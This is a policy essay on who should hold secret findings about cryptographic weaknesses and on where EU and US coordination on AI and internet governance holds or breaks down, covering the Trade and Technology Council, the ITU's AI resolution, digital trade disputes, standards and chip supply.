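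There are good reasons to withhold the details. Naming an algorithm would show attackers where to look, and in 2008 researchers worked out the flaw within two weeks from much less than a full description. The companies don't keep everything secret, however. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail because neither affected any system in use.

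Publication let other people check those results. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) that checking is easy when an attack runs in a few hours, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. A subtler result may need a computer-checked proof, and experts to confirm that it proves the right claim. Outsiders cannot check the December findings in either way. Kaminsky solved the same problem by briefing two researchers who doubted him. Anthropic and OpenAI could similarly brief independent cryptographers, but their statement mentions no such review.

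### Who holds the secrets

One way to combine speed, secrecy and openness is to have a small vetted group deal with urgent facts and an open body write the general rules. The December findings are an example. In 2016 NIST invited cryptographers everywhere to propose methods that would resist quantum computers. Researchers spent years attacking one another's proposals in public and broke two prominent ones in 2022. NIST published the first finished standards in 2024. The process was slow, but when the two companies found weaknesses in the old methods, they could recommend a replacement without revealing those weaknesses.

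The objection is that the vetted group then has the real power. The Rupture Brief argues that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two AI companies and the officials they consult. These companies and officials decide which facts are urgent, who hears them and how worried everyone else should be. An open body may then base its rules on whatever evidence they choose to release.

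Members of the group may also have their own reasons to keep quiet. The NSA protects American communications but also spies on foreign ones, and security flaws can help it spy. It reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before telling the company. In 2017, after details of the flaw had leaked, attackers used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. In December 2026 the NSA urged people to replace the weak cryptography, which would end any use the agency had for the flaws. That is reassuring, but outsiders cannot know what else it has withheld.

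Urgent decisions can also be hard for an open body to reverse. In May 2018, ICANN's Board used an emergency power to let companies hide domain owners' details. Measures adopted under that power can last at most a year, and the community was supposed to write a permanent policy in that time. The permanent policy took full effect only in August 2025, and an interim policy kept the Board's approach in place until then.

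The seriousness of the objection depends on what the group controls. In 2008 any operator could refuse the fix, and the secret was due to come out after a month. The 2008 group had a great deal of influence for about four months and very little afterwards. The December group has no deadline, although people can still ignore its advice. The objection is strongest when a vetted group controls the release of models, as it can under the secret American framework, because a developer can hardly refuse and the public may never learn the reasons.

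An open body could reduce this power by deciding in advance who may join the group, who else must be told, how long a fact may stay secret and who can extend the deadline. FIRST already does something like this for severity ratings. It takes public comments on a common scale, which response teams then use to rate flaws they have not yet made public. A similar arrangement would suit flaws in AI safeguards, which developers can fix and then disclose.

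Deadlines work less well for facts that no fix will make safe, such as a new way to make a dangerous virus. Independent reviewers would have to see such facts in confidence and report publicly on whether the group had good reason to withhold them. The public would have to trust the reviewers, who would at least not work for the company or agency whose secrets they were checking.

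## Where EU and US coordination holds and where it breaks down

A safety test of a frontier model is more useful if the EU and the US both accept the result. Most of the leading developers are American, and the EU has the most detailed law that applies to them. From 2021 to 2024, EU and US officials could work on such issues in a joint council. The two sides have since disagreed on much of digital policy, though more on AI than on the internet itself.

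### The Trade and Technology Council

The EU and the United States set up the Trade and Technology Council at a summit in Brussels in June 2021, partly to repair relations after the tariff disputes of Donald Trump's first term. European commissioners and members of the US cabinet met once or twice a year. Between meetings, ten working groups of officials dealt with subjects such as chip supply, export controls and technical standards. The council could not change either side's laws or tariffs, but through it officials learned of each other's plans early and got to know whom to call. Those contacts helped in 2022, when the two sides had to coordinate export controls against Russia within days of its invasion of Ukraine.

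In December 2022 the council published a joint roadmap for measuring whether AI systems are trustworthy and managing their risks. Officials promised to agree on terminology, work together in international standards bodies and keep track of new risks. Terminology was a sensible place to start, because agencies that define "bias" differently cannot compare their test results. Expert groups published shared definitions of 65 terms in May 2023 and a longer list in April 2024.

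Ministers also announced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers when they met in Luleå, Sweden, in May 2023. The work moved to the G7, which adopted the Hiroshima code that autumn.

None of this changed what a company had to do. A developer could not use the shared glossary to show a European regulator that it had met the AI Act, and the US had no equivalent law to align with. The council was also intergovernmental. Unions and employers advised it through a labour dialogue, and companies lobbied it, but officials wrote the texts.

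The EU-US Trade and Technology Council held its sixth and last ministerial meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. It had no treaty or permanent staff and depended on the Biden administration and the Commission wanting to meet. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, transatlantic talks turned to tariffs, and the council lapsed without anyone abolishing it.

### Whether the UN should govern AI

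The EU and the United States quickly diverged in their public positions on international bodies. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the EU endorsed the final declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused to sign. The United States still opposed AI rules at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, where India hoped more than 80 countries would endorse a declaration, according to Common Dreams.

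Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, represented the EU at the Global Dialogue in July 2026. According to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), an account by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU wanted a credible scientific baseline and "effective multistakeholder collaboration to avoid a race to the bottom". The EU also linked AI governance to human rights law and argued that people will not adopt technology they do not trust.

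DENIC reports that the US government rejected the Dialogue. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau had given the reasons in Washington eleven days before it opened. He told allied governments to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" at the UN and at China's new AI organisation in Shanghai, and argued that American companies, not governments, had developed the most advanced AI, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September, Michael Kratsios also warned the Security Council against a drift toward global governance.

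Non-binding UN language can gain weight through repetition, as the Tunis definition of internet governance has. A government that expects the same to happen with AI has a reason to object early, even though the Dialogue produces only a non-binding summary. American diplomats objected early in the WSIS+20 talks, where they edited the draft down to individual verbs. In their October 2025 edits, they had ministers "acknowledge" the work on the UN's scientific panel instead of welcoming it, and rewrote a paragraph on employment so that it no longer mentioned AI displacing workers.

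The EU's member states have given up some control to common institutions, and EU officials tend to see a weak international text as a first step toward stronger rules. American officials fear that such texts will lead to stronger rules, especially in bodies where China has many allies.

American companies have been less wary than their government. Executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia joined a commission on AI that the ITU announced in July 2026. DENIC reports that the commission intends to promote a multi-stakeholder approach but has no members from civil society.

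### The ITU's resolution on AI

The disagreement became more specific at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, whose member states meet every four years to set its priorities. They adopted the agency's first resolution on AI at their 2022 conference in Bucharest. It drew on drafts including Canada and the United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022) and one from European states. The resolution was modest, asking the ITU to continue its AI work on telecommunications "within its mandate and core competencies", according to Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*.

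In October 2026 the United States proposed to rewrite the ITU's resolution on artificial intelligence. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, by the telecommunications specialist Anthony Rutkowski, the amendment would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove the references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. The ITU's list of the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) shows that the amendment was posted on 25 October, fifteen days before the conference opened in Doha. Most of the other American amendments appeared in the same few days, so the United States probably did not choose the date with this resolution in mind.

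Trump had promoted the name "super intelligence" at the UN General Assembly in September while other leaders asked for stronger safeguards, according to Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Replacing "artificial intelligence" with this name in an international resolution could cause confusion, because the OECD and the EU have both defined "artificial intelligence", while researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A telecoms ministry, for example, might be unsure whether the new resolution still covered the software that manages its mobile networks.

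This administration was bound to object to part of the old text. ITU's *Resolution 214* (2022) begins by recalling the UN's 2030 Agenda for sustainable development. In March 2025, the United States told the General Assembly that it "rejects and denounces" that agenda. This would explain cutting a line or two, but the ban on governance work went much further, even though the resolution already confined the ITU to telecommunications.

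EU ministers had settled their position months before the American text was posted in October. The Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), approved on 8 June, put the defence of a "multistakeholder, human centric and human rights-based governance model" first. The two texts are hard to reconcile, since work on human rights and AI is difficult to separate from work on ethics. European states also proposed their own changes to the resolution through CEPT, the association of Europe's postal and telecoms authorities. Rutkowski calls these changes modest, along with the proposals from African states, Arab states and Australia and a joint one from China, India and Viet Nam, which makes the American proposal the outlier among the six.

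The conference ended on 27 November. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, 179 of the ITU's 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's formal results. The priorities include AI standards for security and interoperability. The ITU could pursue these technical subjects with or without the American ban, so they are not evidence of who won. The closing announcement omits how the conference settled its disputed proposals on internet governance, and only authorised ITU users can open the provisional Final Acts.

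### EU digital law as a trade dispute

EU digital laws usually place the heaviest duties on the largest companies, which are mostly American. Under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how dominant platforms can treat rivals and customers, the Commission had named seven "gatekeepers" by 2024. Five were American technology companies, and the other two were China's ByteDance and Booking, a Dutch travel site with an American owner. The Commission views the law as applying the same size threshold to every company, but the Trump administration thinks it penalizes American companies for succeeding and has treated it as a trade barrier that justifies tariffs.

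| Date | Who acted | Measure | Threatened or taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | President Trump | Told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and rules | Threatened |
| April 2025 | European Commission | Fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act | Taken |
| August 2025 | President Trump | Promised tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries that kept digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory | Threatened |
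| 5 December 2025 | European Commission | Fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, which covers online content and advertising | Taken |
| 16 December 2025 | US Trade Representative | Named European companies, including Mistral AI and SAP, that could face fees or restrictions | Threatened |
| 23 December 2025 | US State Department | Barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States | Taken |

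The August threat came four days after the two sides published a joint statement on trade. The statement capped US tariffs on most European goods at 15 per cent and committed both sides to addressing "unjustified digital trade barriers". They evidently disagreed on which barriers were unjustified. The Commission maintained that its digital laws had never been up for negotiation.

The dispute extended to AI rules in April 2025, when the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission finished the code anyway, but later that year it proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties. Critics suspected American pressure, but the standards for those duties were late and European companies also wanted a delay, so the timing alone is poor evidence that the threats worked.

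The main damage may be to technical cooperation. Suppose the AI Office asks an American developer for test results under the AI Act. In a purely technical relationship, CAISI could help both interpret them. But if Washington sees the request as part of a trade dispute, a CAISI official who helps may seem to be helping the other side.

### Which standards count as international

This dispute is calmer and much older, and it directly concerns the internet's institutions. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards but do not list the bodies whose standards qualify.

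The EU and the United States define international standards differently. A 2012 EU regulation limits the term to standards adopted by the ITU or by ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards organisations. This excludes the IETF protocols on which the internet runs. The United States judges a standards body by how it works, using principles that a WTO committee agreed in 2000, including openness, transparency and consensus. Standards from the IETF or an American engineering association can therefore count as international too.

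The EU has a workaround for this for the internet. The same regulation lets the Commission, after consulting a multi-stakeholder platform, approve technical specifications from other bodies for use in public purchasing. In 2014 it approved IPv6, the IETF's newer system of internet addresses, so a city council could require it when buying network equipment. But the approval does not give products that meet the specification a presumption of conformity with EU law.

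The EU has also limited the influence of foreign companies on its own standards. Companies, including American and Chinese ones, can be voting members of ETSI, the European telecoms standards body. But under a law adopted in December 2022, only national standards bodies may take the main decisions on standards that the Commission has requested. Those standards can have legal effects, so the EU had good reason not to let foreign companies vote on them. American companies could equally object that they had to follow standards they could no longer vote on.

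The EU and the US would both gain from a shared AI standard, but each would prefer its own. An American company that has followed NIST's risk framework gets no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act when it sells a hiring tool in Europe. NIST once published a table matching parts of its framework to a draft of the Act, which could save the company's lawyers time but had no legal force. The US government wants other countries to adopt American standards along with American models and chips.

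### Chips, models and digital sovereignty

European governments and companies depend on American suppliers for most of their advanced models and AI chips, and three American companies provide most of the cloud computing sold in Europe. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that the US government could interrupt that supply within hours. Europeans usually call reducing this risk "digital sovereignty". The EU's plans include AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models, for which the Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025.

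Even with European computing centres, the EU would still depend on the United States. In the joint trade statement of August 2025, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to rivals. A gigafactory in Germany could protect its customers if an American cloud company withdrew its service, but it would help much less if the United States stopped exporting the chips.

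Jacob Helberg, the US under-secretary of state responsible for economic growth, criticised governments that try to control every layer of their technology. At a Washington summit on 25 June 2026, he recommended "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to the next breakthroughs in partnership with others, IANS reports. There is an economic case for this, because copying the whole chip industry would be very expensive for Europe and would probably produce worse chips. But it leaves open what happens to a hospital if its supplier has to switch off a model, as Anthropic had done thirteen days before the speech.

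American control over chips worried Europeans before Trump returned to office. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. Ten EU members could buy them fairly freely, while the other 17, including Poland, faced limits. Two European commissioners protested at once, because data centres in Poland and Germany belong to the same single market but would not be able to buy the same chips. The Trump administration cancelled the rule that May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

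Europe also has some leverage, because ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Neither the EU nor the US can produce these chips without the other, or without Taiwan, where most of the factories are.

### Where the two sides still agree

The EU and the United States agree most consistently in opposing intergovernmental control of the internet. When ITU members met in Dubai in 2012 to revise the 1988 treaty on international telecommunications, some governments wanted it to cover the internet. The United States and the EU's member states refused to sign the result. DENIC reports that before the 2026 Doha conference, Russia planned to raise the issue of state oversight of critical internet resources again, and there were proposals to reopen the 1988 treaty. The EU and the United States therefore had the same reasons to defend ICANN, the IETF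 and the regional address registries at Doha, even though they had different ideas about an AI resolution there.

The WSIS+20 talks are a more complicated example. The EU wanted the UN to make the IGF permanent, but the American position was less clear. In its October edits, the United States placed reserves on the draft's entire sections on internet governance and AI, including the paragraph that made the forum permanent. A reserve means that a delegation has not yet accepted a text, and negotiators often use one to keep their options open. The edits left in place a sentence rejecting "state-controlled or fragmented Internet architectures". In December the Assembly adopted the outcome by consensus, as WACC's *WSIS+20 Outcomes* records, with the permanent forum in it. The United States had been much less enthusiastic than the EU but did not insist on a vote. The forum was probably easy to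 accept because it cannot make decisions.

The EU also joined Pax Silica in June 2026. The US State Department had launched the group in December 2025 to secure supplies for the AI industry, from minerals to chips and data centres, among countries it trusted. Europe has much to gain because it buys most of its chips abroad and China dominates the processing of several minerals used to make them. The group also suits the administration's preference for working with chosen partners rather than through organisations open to every state.

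The EU's membership does not mean it has accepted American views on regulation. Helberg presented a separate Declaration on AI Opportunity at the June summit, and Landau counted more than 20 countries that supported its light approach to regulating AI. The EU began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models five weeks later.

Contacts between testing bodies have attracted less attention. The EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, agreed at Leuven in 2024 to exchange scientific information, and that July they held a technical dialogue on subjects including the labelling of AI-generated content. In November 2024 both sides helped launch an international network of ten such bodies. The network has run joint tests, in which institutes run the same evaluations and compare results, which is useful because small differences in method, such as the wording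 of a prompt, can change a model's score. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science", which made the network easier for the Trump administration to support.

There are unofficial channels too. Tanner and colleagues prepared their Brookings briefing for a July 2026 meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which since 2020 has brought officials from the EU, the United States and five other governments together with companies and researchers. European countries are also creating more possible partners. DENIC reports that Germany and France agreed in July 2026 that their new AI security institutes would work together.

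These contacts survive partly because they commit nobody to much. Two laboratories can agree that a model scored 70 per cent on a test of hacking skill while their governments disagree about whether to allow its release. For the same reason, the contacts have not settled any of the four disputes.

### What each side would have to concede

US hostility to UN work on AI comes largely from the present administration. Under Biden, the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024 and signed the Council of Europe's AI convention that September, on the same day as the EU. US opposition to ITU control of the internet is much older and has continued under both parties.

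The trade dispute predates Trump. President Obama complained in 2015 that some European action against American internet companies was commercially motivated, and Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, criticised the Digital Markets Act while the EU was still drafting it. Neither administration threatened to restrict chip exports over the dispute or barred a former European commissioner from entering the US. A different president might drop those methods but would probably keep the complaint. The standards dispute goes back decades and has little to do with Trump. European worries about dependence grew after the Snowden leaks of 2013 and again with Biden's chip rule, though the June suspension made them far more urgent.

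| Dispute | What the United States would have to concede | What the EU would have to concede |
|---|---|---|
| International bodies | Take part in UN discussions of AI and drop the proposed ban on ITU governance work | Agree that UN bodies will not set binding rules or tests for frontier models |
| Digital law | Challenge EU decisions in court or at the WTO, without tariffs or visa bans | Give companies earlier warning and more time to correct a breach before a fine |
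| Technical standards | Accept that European authorities decide what protection a test must show | Accept tests by approved American laboratories, and recognise standards from more bodies |
| Chips and models | Promise allied customers notice, reasons and a way to appeal before cutting off access | Apply American-style controls on resale to rivals, and keep public contracts open to American suppliers |

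The concessions on standards look the most achievable, because the two sides have made similar ones before. Each used to inspect drug factories in the other's territory. Under an agreement they updated in 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration and European authorities can rely on each other's inspections, while each side keeps its own rules on which medicines to approve. A similar agreement on AI could let CAISI and the AI Office accept each other's test results and still reach different decisions about a model. But the drug regulators needed years of checking each other's inspectors before they trusted them, and methods for testing AI are much less settled.

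On international bodies, the EU would give up little that it could otherwise get, because the UN has no prospect of adopting binding rules for frontier models as long as the United States and China must both agree. The American concession would be harder politically but would require little in practice, because attending a discussion creates no binding obligations.

Digital law is more difficult. The Commission can change how it enforces a law, but if it softened a decision in return for lower tariffs, every later decision would be open to the same bargaining. Many members of the European Parliament would object, as would the smaller European companies the Digital Markets Act is supposed to help. The US administration would have to give up a threat it believes has worked.

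The American promise on access would be the hardest. If the US government learned that attackers were using a model against power stations, it would not want to wait for a European customer's appeal before cutting off access. A narrower promise could let the government cut off access in emergencies but require it to give allies its reasons within a few days, and to let hospitals and other essential services keep a restricted version in the meantime. Even this promise would require developers to know much more about who their customers are than Anthropic did in June.
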